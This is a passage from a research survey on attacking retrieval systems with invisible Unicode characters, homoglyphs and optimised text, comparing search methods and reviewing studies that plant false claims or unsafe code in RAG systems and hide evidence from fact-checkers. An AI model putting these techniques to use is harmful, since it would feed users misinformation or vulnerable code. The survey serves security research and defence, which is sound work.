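The attacker needs a score for every version he tries. Stambolic and colleagues assume he can get unlimited scores from the embedding model without seeing its internals. This is realistic if he can run the same model on his own computer or pay for access to it. It is much less realistic for a live search engine, which shows only the order of results and may take days to pick up changes to a page.

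An attacker targeting a lexical retriever can often skip the search for edits, because he can work out an edit's effect from the BM25 formula and the tokeniser's rules.

### Four ways to search

Random choice is the simplest method:

1. Pick B positions and characters at random.
2. Score the edited document.
3. Repeat many times and keep the best version.

After 8,000 random tries, the attacker has a better than 99.9% chance of having found at least one set among the best 0.1% of all possible sets. This doesn't help if the sets that work are much rarer than that. A common refinement is to start from one version, change part of it at random, and keep the change if the score improves. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text, used random search against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and a gradient-based method against an open model. Gradients show how a small change in each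 token's vector would affect the score, and OpenAI doesn't reveal them. The attacks added ten visible passages to a collection of 8 million and succeeded for 72% to 76% of test queries about Harry Potter. Random search can therefore be competitive, at least when the program can choose every word.

Greedy search builds the set one edit at a time:

1. Score every possible single edit.
2. Keep the best one.
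3. Score every possible addition to that version and again keep the best.
4. Stop when the budget runs out or no addition helps.

Beam search works in the same way but keeps several versions at each step. The number it keeps, b, is the beam width:

1. Score every possible single edit.
2. Keep the best b versions.
3. Add every possible further edit to each of them and score the results.
4. Remove duplicates and keep the best b.
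5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the best version found at any step.

*TextAttack* (2020), a toolkit for testing language models, describes greedy search as beam search with a width of one. Removing duplicates matters because a program can add the same four edits in 24 different orders, and copies of one version could otherwise fill the beam.

Differential evolution works on complete sets of edits from the start. Boucher and colleagues used it in *Bad Characters*, and Stambolic and colleagues adapted it to retrieval:

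1. Create a population of random candidates. Each is a list of position–character pairs, and a position of −1 means that the pair is unused.
2. For each candidate, combine three others into a "mutant".
3. Mix the mutant's numbers with those of the original candidate to make a child.
4. Score the child and let it replace its parent if it does better.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations and return the best candidate.

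The standard formula for the second step is

mutant = x₁ + F × (x₂ − x₃)

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three other candidates and F controls the size of the change. *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack* (2022), which applied the method to CAPTCHA images, set F to 0.5. If the three candidates have an edit at positions 40, 100 and 60, the mutant's edit goes at 40 + 0.5 × 40 = 60.

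This arithmetic makes some sense for positions, because neighbouring positions are often in the same word, but little for characters. Their numbers in the program's list are arbitrary, so a character halfway between two good ones need not be good itself.

Differential evolution is attractive mainly because its population is varied. *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution* (2020) argues that this variety helps the search escape local optima (solutions that no small change improves), where greedy search often gets stuck. *DeRAG* (2025) also used differential evolution with retrieval similarity as the score, but to choose visible tokens.

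Edits can harm retrieval even when the search for them targets a different model. *Fact-Saboteurs* used differential evolution to find Unicode edits that lowered a fact-checking model's confidence in the correct verdict, and these edits also harmed retrieval.

### What each method costs

Suppose an attacker is considering 10 characters at each of the 200 positions in a short passage. That gives 2,000 possible single edits, and the attacker wants to make four. The times below assume a computer that can score 1,000 versions a second.

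| Method | Versions to score | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search on the most sensitive positions | 240 | Under a second |
| Greedy search | About 8,000 | 8 seconds |
| Differential evolution, 50 candidates for 160 generations | About 8,000 | 8 seconds |
| Beam search, width 5 | About 32,000 | 32 seconds |
| Every set of four edits | About 7 × 10¹¹ | About 21 years |

Beam search scores 2,000 versions in the first step and 5 × 2,000 in each of the next three. Random choice and differential evolution have no fixed number of versions to score, because the attacker decides when to stop.

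The method in the table that needs the fewest scores first tests each position once, which takes 200 scores, and then tries all 10 characters at only the four most sensitive positions. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, compared search algorithms for attacks on language models. For long texts or when time is short, they recommend a similar greedy search that first ranks words by importance. Otherwise they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimisation, which also works with several candidates at once.

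Web pages are long texts in this sense. With 4,500 positions, the same beam search would have to score 720,000 versions, and each would take longer to process. A fast computer could still do this for one page and one query, but an attacker who pays for each score might prefer a cheaper method.

### When a beam finds what greedy search misses

The extra computation for beam search is worthwhile only if some edits work much better together than their separate effects suggest. In an invented example, an attacker has three possible edits and can make at most two. The page needs a similarity of at least 0.62 to enter the top-k.

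| Edits made | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| A | 0.58 |
| B | 0.55 |
| C | 0.53 |
| A and B | 0.59 |
| A and C | 0.57 |
| B and C | 0.66 |

Greedy search chooses A, the best single edit, then adds B and finishes with a score of 0.59, too low for the top-k. A beam of width two keeps both A and B after the first step, then tries adding C to B and finds that this pair scores 0.66. Greedy search never tries B and C together because neither is useful alone.

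The beam finds the pair only because B came second. If a fourth edit had scored 0.56 alone, it would have taken B's place, and a beam of two would probably have missed the pair too. In the larger search above, the beam would find a useful pair only if one of the two edits ranked among the best five of 2,000 by itself.

In keyword search, two edits can raise a page's score together when neither does so alone. Suppose the query is "card" and a page of average length contains only "postcards", in a system that does not reduce words to their root form. A zero-width space before "card" produces "post" and "cards", and one after it produces "postcard" and "s". Neither edit alone creates a match, so the score stays at 0. Both edits together produce "post", "card" and "s", which raises the score to about 6.85 with the word frequencies used earlier for BM25.

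Beam search would probably miss this pair, because almost every edit scores 0 on its own, which leaves no basis for keeping the right ones. A program could find the pair by trying all 2 million, and a person who knows the tokeniser's rules could find it at once. Two invisible characters might similarly isolate a familiar word for a dense retriever with a byte-level tokeniser. How often such pairs occur is unknown. If they are rare, greedy search will find nearly everything that beam search does with a quarter of the computation.

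### Beam search in attacks with visible words

Several studies have used beam search against dense retrievers, but they all change or add visible words, so none of them tests Unicode edits.

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, set out to plant a false claim in a RAG system. He starts with the passage that already ranks first for the target query, adjusts its wording, and then has a language model add a sentence containing the claim. For the first stage he uses what he calls Coordinated Beam Search, with the objective

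maximise sim(q, d) − 0.1 × max(0, P − 50)

where sim is the similarity of the two embeddings and P is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a language model. The second term penalises awkward wording.

In each round, the program uses gradients to pick the three positions where a change would matter most and ten replacement tokens for each. It then searches the combinations using a beam of width five and accepts the best one if its perplexity is at most 50. Only one version goes on to the next round, so the search is greedy across rounds. It runs for up to 500 rounds and takes about 15 minutes per document.

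Qian attacked the retriever Contriever on two collections. One had 361,000 passages and 3,452 queries from Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia. The other was MS MARCO, with 6,980 queries. The planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of the Natural Questions queries and 81.3% of the MS MARCO queries, compared with 81.2% and 76.4% for the best of the four earlier attacks he reimplemented.

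These figures partly reflect the fact that the original passage already ranked first. The rewording was meant to keep it findable after the false claim was added. Without the rewording, adding the claim cut the success rate on Natural Questions to 38.2%. Oddly, the reworded passage scored exactly 84.6% both with and without the claim. Starting from random passages lowered the success rate by 22.1 points, to about 63%, so the method can also promote text that was not already at the top.

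The study provides only weak evidence that the beam itself helps. A greedy version that changed one token at a time reached 79.8%, 4.8 points less than the full method. But the full method also changes three tokens together, so the gain could come from that, from the beam, or from both. Yoo and colleagues warned about this problem in 2020, noting that many papers introduced a new search algorithm and changed the set of permitted edits at the same time.

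Qian also tested the finished documents on five other retrievers, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Cohere, where they reached the top ten for 64.7% of queries on average. But Li and colleagues found that documents made for one model almost never worked on another. This difference may be largely because Qian started with relevant passages, while Li and colleagues generated their documents from scratch.

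Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SentAttack*, tried to promote documents that started far down the ranking. Their attacker sees only the top ten results, so the first step is to train a substitute for the retriever. The attacker submits queries, submits each returned document as a new query, and uses the results to train the substitute on which documents should rank higher.

He then gathers documents related to the target query, sorts them into five clusters, and attaches the central document of each cluster to the target document. This gives five starting versions. The program improves each one by replacing words with synonyms, using the objective

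minimise 0.4 × |d − c|² + 0.6 × (1 − cos(q, d))

where d, c and q are the vectors of the edited document, the attached document and the query. The first term keeps the combined text close to the attached document's topic, and the second brings it closer to the query. Gradients from the substitute model show which words matter most and which synonyms to try. A beam keeps the three best versions from one round to the next, so an early choice that looks second-best can still win.

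Wei and colleagues tested the attack on 300 queries from each of two MS MARCO collections. For full documents, the table shows how often the target reached the top ten. MCARA is an earlier attack and the strongest of those they compared.

| Target's original rank | Full attack | Synonyms only | Attached document only | MCARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101–200 | 55.4% | 47.2% | 27.4% | 43.5% |
| 201–1,000 | 51.9% | 32.8% | 15.8% | 28.1% |
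| Below 1,000 | 34.9% | 15.6% | 4.5% | 24.4% |

The synonym-only version is the closest to a Unicode attack because it works within the existing text. It did well on documents ranked just outside the top hundred, but it moved fewer than one in six of those ranked below 1,000 into the top ten. Synonyms also have an advantage over odd code points because the model has learned their meanings.

Giving the attacker direct access to the target model instead of the substitute raised the success rate only from 35.2% to 38.8% on a mixed sample of documents. Wei and colleagues did not compare beam search with greedy search, so their results do not show how much beam search contributed.

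Both attacks use gradients, but beam search doesn't need them. *Adversarial Decoding* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) builds a text one token at a time, with a language model proposing ten next tokens for each of the ten best partial texts. Each candidate's score combines its readability with its average similarity to a set of queries, and the attacker needs only embeddings from the retriever. A 30-token text takes about 2,900 scores and less than two minutes to generate. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) also uses beam search because it needs only scores. The paper appends text to the descriptions of add-on skills for AI agents and tests the method on three embedding models, including one from OpenAI.

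Beam search can also push a document out of the results. Agarwal et al. (2023), in *Towards Effective Paraphrasing for Information Disguise*, rephrased sentences from online posts so that searching for the new wording would not find the original post. With a beam width of ten and three rounds of changes, they kept every document from the source post out of the top 20 for 82% of 1,748 sentences. They changed the query rather than the document, so this is not hiding in the sense used here. Their program also rejected any version whose text was already in the beam, which prevents the duplicate problem.

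### Has anyone combined beam search with Unicode edits?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of beam search over Unicode edits, against either lexical or dense retrievers. In the nearest study, Stambolic and colleagues searched over invisible characters and measured retrieval, but they used differential evolution. *Out of Sight* also searches for effective invisible characters, using a substitute model, but it aims to disrupt how language models compress web pages.

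The combination is therefore a proposal, though researchers have tested its parts separately. An attacker could adapt Zhang and colleagues' beam search by replacing the language model's suggested tokens with a list of position–character pairs. The attacker could also drop the readability score, since the visible words stay the same.

An attacker using beam search for Unicode edits would lose some of the efficiency of the attacks by Qian and by Wei and colleagues, which use gradients to narrow thousands of possible replacements down to a few dozen. Gradients are a poor guide to Unicode edits because they only estimate the effect of changing the existing tokens, and an edit can change how the whole word is split into tokens. The search would probably have to score every candidate or rely on a rough ranking of positions.

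It is also unclear whether beam search would do better than differential evolution or the simpler methods. A fair comparison would give each method the same documents, allowed characters, maximum number of edits and number of scores. With 32,000 scores, for example, greedy search could start from four different first edits and keep the best result, which might remove much of beam search's advantage.

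## How well have these edits worked in tests?

In published tests, Unicode edits have hidden pages from clean queries and made them appear for queries with matching edits, often in more than 90% of cases. They have been far less effective at raising a page's rank. The main tests of working search engines come from a 2023 study by Boucher and colleagues, who did not try to raise any page's rank for a clean query. They assumed an attacker who can publish websites and get them indexed, but cannot push them above similar sites run by others.

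### An altered copy of Wikipedia

Boucher and colleagues built their test from Simple Wikipedia, an edition in basic English that had 224,219 articles at the time. They removed the formatting and pictures, then prepared each article in eight versions:

- a clean version, as a control
- three versions with an invisible character between every two neighbouring characters: the zero-width space, the zero-width joiner, or the zero-width non-joiner (which keeps neighbouring letters apart in scripts such as Arabic)
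- one in which a randomly chosen homoglyph replaced each character
- one with the text reversed behind a right-to-left override
- two with an added X, followed in one by a backspace and in the other by the delete character, U+007F.

Each page received one score of 0 or 1 for hiding and another for surfacing, with the article's title as the query, and the scores were averaged over all articles. Only the separate tests on the open web and on chatbots measured disruption, the share of the original results that an edited query loses.

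Elasticsearch was the easiest engine to test because the researchers could run it (version 8.5.3) on their own computer and index the whole of Simple Wikipedia in all eight versions. They could not add pages directly to Google or Bing, so they put all eight versions of 100 randomly chosen articles on a public website and asked both companies to index it. After the team had tried for a year, Google still had not indexed every page. Bing had indexed even fewer, although the team launched a second copy of the site and pooled the results. The Google figures are therefore based on at most 100 articles per edit, and the Bing figures on fewer.

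For the hiding test, the researchers searched for the clean title among pages with only one kind of edit. Each page had at most 99 competitors for ten places on Google, so a page that didn't appear almost certainly no longer matched the query. For the surfacing test, they searched for the edited title across all versions. On Google and Bing, the page competed with a few hundred other test pages but not with the rest of the web, so the surfacing results are less conclusive than the hiding results.

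### Hiding and surfacing on three search engines

The table shows how far each edit's score differed from the clean control's, in percentage points.

| Edit | Google: hiding | Google: surfacing | Bing: hiding | Bing: surfacing | Elasticsearch: hiding | Elasticsearch: surfacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | +100 | +6 | +98 | −11 | +99 | −98 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | +1 | +6 | +98 | −5 | +99 | +1 |
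| Zero-width joiner | +2 | −5 | +98 | −25 | +99 | +1 |
| Homoglyphs | +100 | +58 | +98 | −27 | +99 | +1 |
| Right-to-left override | +100 | +59 | +77 | +2 | +99 | +1 |
| X and backspace | +100 | −19 | +58 | −58 | +99 | +1 |
| X and delete | +96 | −21 | +69 | −41 | +99 | +1 |

On Google, clean queries still found nearly all the pages that contained the zero-width joiner or non-joiner. The other five edits hid almost every page.

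Google's surfacing scores are harder to interpret because the clean control also scored low. The best edit scored 59 points above the control and the worst 21 points below it, so the control must have scored between about 21% and 41%. Boucher and colleagues suspect that Google treated the clean, joiner and non-joiner versions as duplicates and showed one of them at random. A random choice among three would put the control at about 33%, within that range. On that assumption, pages edited with homoglyphs or the override surfaced about nine times in ten. Pages edited with the zero-width space surfaced only about four times in ten, even though none of them had appeared for clean queries.

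On Bing, every edit hid most of the pages it was used on. Edits with negative surfacing scores could still work, because the scores are measured against a control that surfaced at least 58% of the time. A page with zero-width spaces scored 11 points below the control, so it still surfaced at least 47% of the time. Boucher and colleagues conclude that Bing had few or no defences, and attribute the uneven scores to the small number of indexed pages.

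Elasticsearch gave the clearest results, on a much larger collection of pages. All seven edits hid nearly every page, and all but the zero-width space also surfaced nearly every page. The researchers added two gentler versions for this engine, one with zero-width spaces only in the title and one with homoglyphs picked by hand to look closer to the originals. They report that pages with either edit surfaced well. The title-only result is weak evidence because the article text was unedited and could have matched the query by itself.

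The attacker in this study doesn't know which search engine the victim will use, so he needs an edit that works on all of them. Only the right-to-left override hid most pages and surfaced them at least as reliably as the clean control on all three engines (Google, Bing and Elasticsearch). Homoglyphs did about as well on Google and Elasticsearch but surfaced pages less reliably on Bing.

The wiki test put homoglyphs or invisible characters throughout the text, which is far heavier editing than an attacker might do. *How to Spread Disinformation with Unicode*, the researchers' own summary of the work on Light Blue Touchpaper, gives an example that changes only one character of a drug's name. A single changed letter should be enough in keyword search, but the wiki test did not measure this on Google or Bing.

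The wiki test also could not have detected promotion, because Boucher and colleagues recorded whether a page reached the first page of results, not whether it ranked higher than its clean version. Their hiding scores show that most edits instead removed the page from the results for a clean query. Light Blue Touchpaper presents this as an advantage for the attacker, who can hide the pages from regulators and anyone else who types the name normally.

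### Edited queries on the open web

Boucher and colleagues also tested edited queries in searches of the whole web. They took 100 questions from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, inserted one, three, five, seven or nine edits at random positions, and compared the results with those for the clean questions. In a separate test, they gave the edited wiki titles to two chatbots that cite web pages, Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard, and compared the cited pages in the same way. They entered each title in a new chat so that earlier answers could not influence later ones.

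| Edit | Google, nine edits | Bing, nine edits | Bing chatbot | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 68% | 87% | 23% | 37% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 21% | 61% | 18% | 28% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 86% | 27% | 23% |
| Homoglyphs | 77% | 88% | 93% | 100% |
| Right-to-left override | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| X and backspace | Not tested | Not tested | 33% | 40% |
| X and delete | 66% | 90% | 35% | 36% |

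Search results can vary between identical queries, but this can explain little of the disruption measured on Google, because queries with nine zero-width joiners lost only 2% of their results. No edit had so small an effect on Bing, so it is harder to tell how much of the change there was ordinary variation.

With most types of edit, disruption grew gradually as the researchers added more. Boucher and colleagues suggest that a single edit at a random position may miss the important words, while nine are likely to hit some of them. The override was much more damaging, and three overrides were enough to replace about 90% of Google's results.

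Most of the results that replaced the lost ones were ordinary pages. The researchers counted 26,404 results across both engines that appeared only for edited queries. These came from 6,567 websites, most often Wikipedia and the research network ResearchGate. But a few odd pages appeared for many different questions. One document, whose text had a space between every two letters, appeared in Bing's results for 74 questions, and a damaged PDF on a NASA site appeared for 59. The five most frequent pages all came from Bing searches with the override.

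Bing had probably broken these queries into fragments and matched them with pages containing similar fragments. If so, a page full of single letters could turn up for many different edited queries, so an attacker might not need to copy the exact edit in a query. Boucher and colleagues did not test this.

The chatbots' answers changed along with their sources. The researchers used chrF, a score based on shared character sequences, to measure how much the answers to clean and edited titles overlapped. Homoglyphs and the override lowered the score by 85 to 94 points, and the other edits lowered it by 30 to 40 points for Bing's chatbot and 52 to 62 for Bard. The zero-width joiner, which Google's search engine ignored, still changed about a quarter of the pages that Bard cited, so a chatbot may be vulnerable to an edit that the search engine behind it ignores.

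Boucher and colleagues also tested two other kinds of software that often work alongside search: plagiarism checkers and language models that summarise text. A plagiarism checker is a kind of search engine, because it has to find the source of a text. They gave Grammarly's checker 50 well-known quotations with every edit except the two deletion edits, and it recognised none of them. They also edited 500 news articles and had three language models summarise them. The summaries shared little wording with those of the clean articles, even though the team had tuned the edits on only one of the models. AI summaries of edited pages may therefore be distorted.

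These results are dated. Boucher and colleagues notified the operators of both commercial search engines before publishing, and a company can change how it treats a character at any time. Google had already done so once, after the team's earlier report about queries with 250 invisible characters. Both chatbots ran on models from 2023.

### Hiding evidence from a fact-checker

Google and Bing don't reveal how they combine keyword matching with neural networks. *Fact-Saboteurs* offers a more controlled test of hiding, because its target was a system whose design is known. The system checks claims from FEVER, a set of more than 185,000 statements based on Wikipedia. It finds relevant Wikipedia pages and ranks their sentences with a neural retriever based on BERT. A second model, the verifier, then uses the top five sentences to classify the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.

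For each claim, the attack replaced up to five of the retriever's top-ranked sentences with edited versions. In most runs it searched for edits that would mislead a verifier, and in others for edits that would directly lower the retriever's score for the sentence. In every row but the last, the attack could make up to five edits per sentence.

| Edit | Model the search targeted | Edited sentences still retrieved | Accuracy on true claims |
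|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not reported | 89.0% |
| Homoglyphs | Verifier | 55.2% | 39.6% |
| Reordering | Verifier | 55.1% | 37.8% |
| Deletion | Verifier | 60.5% | 38.9% |
| Homoglyphs | Retriever | 31.5% | 62.3% |
| Homoglyphs, more edits allowed | Retriever | 16.5% | 25.9% |

The paper gives no retrieval figure for unedited sentences. The attacked sentences came from the retriever's top five results, so it should have retrieved nearly all of them before the edits. If so, edits aimed at the verifier hid about four in ten sentences from the retriever as a side effect, while homoglyphs aimed at the retriever hid about seven in ten, or more than eight in ten with more edits.

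Pushing more sentences out of the top five did not always reduce accuracy more. With five edits, homoglyphs aimed at the verifier left more sentences in the top five than those aimed at the retriever, but cut accuracy much further, because the verifier often could not use an edited sentence even when it received one. *Fact-Saboteurs* suggests that the retriever was worse at identifying the important words, because it may give weight to any word that the claim and the sentence share, even "is".

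Visible changes could also hide evidence. When a language model replaced important words with others that fitted the context, only 30.3% of the evidence sentences stayed in the top five, about the same as with homoglyphs aimed at the retriever. But these replacements often damaged the grammar or meaning, while the homoglyphs left the sentences looking the same.

The attack worked only when the edited sentence replaced the original. When the attacker added edited copies but left the originals in place, accuracy on true claims stayed at 88.3%, almost the same as without an attack. This limits the attack on the web, where a company can hide bad news in its own filing but not in a newspaper's report.

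### Editing code to mislead an AI coding tool

Stambolic and colleagues did attempt promotion with RAG-PULL, an attack meant to make an AI coding tool retrieve an unsafe piece of code. They describe three scenarios. In the promotion scenario, the attacker edits only the code and the user submits a clean query. In the other two, the attacker edits either the query alone or both the query and the code.

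The experiment used SFR-Embedding-Code-2B_R, an embedding model from Salesforce for code search, and 382 invisible characters checked by hand in common fonts and editors. It covered three collections of safe code with matching queries: 239 Java examples, 256 general Python examples and 424 Python examples from a security dataset. The attacker knew every query in advance and could test edits against it.

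For the Java and general Python collections, the target was a short piece of code written to look like a solution to almost any problem, and the attacker could add invisible characters up to half the text's length. For the security collection, the researchers tried four targets with different flaws. They tested limits of 10%, 20% and 30% and counted the best result of the three, which favours the attack.

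The table gives the share of queries for which the target ranked in the top five and, in brackets, the share for which it ranked first. The figures come from the first version of the paper, dated October 2025. Pulse Augur, a news aggregator, lists a second version titled *RAG-Pull: Turning Retrieval into a Code-Injection Channel via Invisible Unicode Perturbations*.

| Collection and target | Only the document edited | Only the query edited | Both edited |
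|---|---|---|---|
| General Python | 17.2% (0%) | 23.4% (3.9%) | 100% (100%) |
| Java | 0% (0%) | 99.6% (99.6%) | 100% (100%) |
| Security: running commands | 16.5% (9.0%) | 44.1% (25.6%) | 100% (74.8%) |
| Security: password check | 1.9% (0.5%) | 5.0% (1.0%) | 100% (95.8%) |
| Security: database query | 3.0% (1.7%) | 2.1% (0%) | 100% (92.0%) |
| Security: loading saved data | 3.1% (1.2%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 100% (91.8%) |

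Surfacing succeeded every time when the query and the target contained the same invisible character. Promotion was much harder. When only the document was edited, the target reached the top five for at most 17.2% of queries, and never for the Java queries.

Even the low promotion figures partly reflect luck and the choice of target. A target ranked at random among 424 other pieces of code would reach the top five 1.2% of the time, so the last three rows are only slightly better than chance. The target that ran commands did better, but Stambolic and colleagues say it had ranked high for many queries before they edited it. They don't report how often each target reached the top five without edits, so readers can't tell from the table how much the edits contributed.

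The collections were also tiny. To reach the top five among 257 items, the target has to outrank about 98% of them. If it outranked 98% of a million documents, it would be around 20,000th. A larger collection is likely to contain many more documents that answer the query well, and the target would have to outrank those too.

Editing only the query brought the target to first place for 238 of the 239 Java queries but rarely worked for three of the four security targets. Stambolic and colleagues don't know why the results varied so much, but they note that the Java queries were shorter and more alike than the Python ones, that the model may have seen more Java in training, and that Java's stricter structure may make its embeddings easier to manipulate. The choice of target also mattered, since code for querying a database has little in common with questions about other topics.

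The paper gives two responses to the weak promotion results. The first is that the edits improved the target's average rank considerably and brought it into the top ten for many more queries. These gains are promotion in the strict sense, but the paper shows them only in charts and doesn't state the average gain. A move from 150th place to 60th would improve the average without affecting what a language model receives.

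Their second reply, that a longer search would find better edits, is plausible. They ran differential evolution with a population of 32 for at most three rounds, or about 128 scores per search on the usual reading of those settings. There are more than 38,000 ways to insert just one invisible character into a target of 100 characters, and the attacker could insert up to 50. A random sample of 128 sets of edits would have only a 12% chance of including one of the best 0.1%. Differential evolution should do better than random choice, but it has little time to improve in three rounds.

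In the general Python collection, the edited target sometimes reached the top five but never first place, because it never came as close to the query as the correct answer did. The correct answer was already very similar to the query, and its score stayed the same. The study doesn't establish whether a longer search would have succeeded or whether invisible characters can't move an unrelated document that far.

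The edits were more effective when the target already resembled the correct answer. In a separate test on the Java collection, the researchers compared each query with two nearly identical pieces of code, one safe and one vulnerable. The safe version was closer to the query for about 80% of unedited queries. When they added invisible characters equal to 5% of the query's length, often just two or three characters, the vulnerable version was closer in most cases. At 20%, it was closer in about 80% of cases. If the edits had only made the comparison random, each version would have been closer about half the time.

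Stambolic and colleagues repeated this test with the edits in the vulnerable code instead of the query, but their figure of about 80% does not separate the two cases. The test also compared only two items at a time, so it does not show where the vulnerable code would rank in a full collection. The test suggests that an attacker is more likely to get a document promoted by starting with a near-copy of one that already ranks well. Stambolic and colleagues recommend this strategy but leave a full test of it to future work.

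## Can the attack work when the query is unknown?

In the tests by Stambolic and colleagues, by Qian, and by Wei and colleagues, the attacker knew the exact query. Someone who edits a web page rarely does, because people search for it later and phrase the same question in many ways. Not knowing the query is an obstacle to promoting a page, or to hiding one from a dense retriever with only a few edits. It matters little for hiding a page from keyword search, because the attacker can edit every word, as Boucher and colleagues did with Simple Wikipedia. It doesn't matter for surfacing, because the attacker writes the query himself.

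### Replacing the query with an average

The usual solution is to collect or invent surrogate queries and look for the document that scores best on average. With m surrogate queries, q₁ to qₘ, the attacker's objective becomes

maximise (s(q₁, d′) + … + s(qₘ, d′)) / m

If the retriever uses cosine similarity and all vectors have length 1, each score is a dot product, and the sum can be rearranged:

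(q₁ · d′ + … + qₘ · d′) / m = q̄ · d′, where q̄ = (q₁ + … + qₘ) / m

In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) use this result to attack dense retrievers. The attacker can move the document's embedding towards the mean query vector, which lies at the centre of the topic the queries share. The search takes no more computation than before, because the attacker computes the mean once and each version of the document then needs one embedding and one dot product, whether there are five surrogate queries or 5,000.

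A document's average similarity to the queries can't exceed the length of their mean vector, which is less than 1 unless all the query vectors point the same way. If 20 queries about one subject have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, the limit is 0.79. If they are about unrelated subjects and have a similarity of 0.1, the limit falls to 0.38, and a document at their centre isn't close to any of them. The method therefore suits an attacker interested in one topic.

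A high average similarity doesn't guarantee that a page will appear in the results. Suppose a page needs a similarity of 0.62 to enter the top-k for each of five queries. A version that scores 0.61 on all five never appears, while one that scores 0.70 on two and 0.50 on three has a lower average (0.58) but appears twice. Attackers use the average anyway because it changes with every small edit and they can calculate it without knowing the competing documents.

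### The same idea in keyword search

BM25 adds up separate points for each query word, so an attacker can guess how likely people are to use each word instead of guessing whole queries:

expected change in score = sum over words of P × Δ

P is the chance that a query contains the word, and Δ is the change in the points the word adds when it does. This follows from the BM25 formula, though none of the studies described here tested it.

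The earlier example, in which a zero-width space splits "postcard" into "post" and "card", shows how it works. The table assumes that all three words are equally rare and uses made-up figures for the share of searchers who use each.

| Word | Change in points | Share of searchers | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| card | +1.33 | 60% | +0.80 |
| post | +6.88 | 5% | +0.34 |
| postcard | −6.91 | 10% | −0.69 |

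The edit gains 0.45 points on average. It would lose 0.93 points if 30% of searchers typed "postcard", and it breaks even at about one searcher in six. Most Unicode edits cannot gain points, because a homoglyph loses points in a word that people search for and changes nothing in a word that nobody searches for. To promote a page, the attacker needs an edit that creates matches worth more than those it destroys.

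### Why the test queries must be new

A search that tries thousands of versions will find some that suit the surrogate queries by chance. In a hypothetical example, each of 32,000 versions changes the similarity to each query by a random amount, typically about 0.01 up or down, independently of the other queries. The best version for a single surrogate query would appear to gain about 0.04, but its expected gain for any other query would be zero. With 20 surrogate queries, this chance gain would shrink to about 0.01, because random changes partly cancel out in an average.

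Real edits do better than this, since an edit that moves a document towards one query also tends to move it towards similar ones. But how much of the gain is real has to be tested, so researchers measure success on "held-out" queries, which play no part in choosing the edits. If the surrogate score keeps rising during the search while the held-out score stays flat or falls, the search is overfitting.

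The source of the held-out queries matters too. A language model asked for 40 questions about a page may produce 40 similar ones, and an attack developed on half of them could work on the other half but fail on queries that people type.

### Promotion with a sample of real queries

Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the query. They added passages to the 8.8 million in MS MARCO and attacked nine retrievers, with full access to each model. Each added passage began with a fixed harmful statement, followed by 100 tokens chosen by an unconstrained gradient-based search.

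| What the attacker had | Passages added | Queries with an added passage in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact query | 1 | 100% on all nine retrievers |
| Half the queries about one concept | 10 | Over 50% on six of the nine |
| 25,000 queries on all subjects | 1 | 0% |
| 25,000 queries on all subjects | 100 | 5% to 20% on most retrievers |

The first row shows results for the queries the attack used, and the other rows show results for held-out queries. The second row is an average over eight concepts, including Harry Potter. When the attacker added several passages, the program sorted the sample queries into one cluster per passage and aimed each passage at the centre of its cluster.

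The researchers also simulated a perfect attack by placing the mean query vectors directly in the index, without finding text that produces them. In the tests on single concepts, the real attack achieved most of the perfect attack's success on every retriever. A better search for tokens could therefore add little, and the main limit is how well one vector can match many queries. That limit also applies to an attacker who uses Unicode edits, but only roughly, because the mean isn't always the vector that reaches the top ten most often.

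### Promotion with invented queries

*MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) assumes a weaker attacker, who has never seen a real query and cannot access the target retriever. The attacker starts with a genuine document, such as a biomedical article, and publishes a rewritten copy that contains a false claim.

A language model first lists the facts in the document. It then writes three questions about each fact in the role of each of six personas from a 1987 model of how people look for information: a novice, a learner, an explorer, a critic, an expert and an analyst. An attack on one fact therefore has 18 surrogate queries. The program works some of these questions into the text and rewrites it for up to 20 rounds. In each round, it scores the candidate texts partly by their average similarity to one question from each persona, measured with a substitute retriever, and partly by how well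 they mislead a language model.

Chen and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, adding one document at a time and testing it on the collection's original question. The target was Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the substitute was BGE-M3. The table shows how often the added document reached the top five with their attack and with a cruder one that pastes queries into the text.

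| Collection | One fact: MIRAGE | One fact: pasted queries | Whole document: MIRAGE | Whole document: pasted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical articles | 75.7% | 69.6% | 40.2% | 32.2% |
| Financial reports | 99.7% | 93.1% | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| News events | 100.0% | 99.9% | 89.7% | 92.5% |

An attacker who has to guess the queries can therefore still promote a document, especially if he knows which fact people will ask about. When he has to cover every fact in a long document, success drops sharply in two of the three collections, as expected if a single vector has to match queries that lie further apart.

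The invented questions were good guesses at the real one. On the biomedical collection, the real question had an average similarity of 0.82 to the invented questions about the same fact, but only 0.43 to the closest set written for another trial. For whole documents, the figures were 0.69 and 0.45.

The averaged objective accounts for only part of the success. The simplest version of the attack reached the top five for 47.2% of the biomedical questions. Listing the facts first raised this to 60.4%, and adding invented questions raised it to 65.6%. Optimising the average similarity added 8.6 points and the personas added 6.1, bringing the rate to 80.3%. It fell to 75.7% when the program also optimised for misleading the language model. Much of the attack's strength probably comes from starting with a copy of a document that already answers the question.

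### Promotion with no queries at all

An attacker can also do without surrogate queries by copying the position of a document that already ranks well. For vectors of length 1, moving a document from d to d′ can't change its similarity to any query by more than the distance between the two points:

|q · d′ − q · d| ≤ |d′ − d|

If the distance is 0.05, for example, the new document scores within 0.05 of the old one on every possible query.

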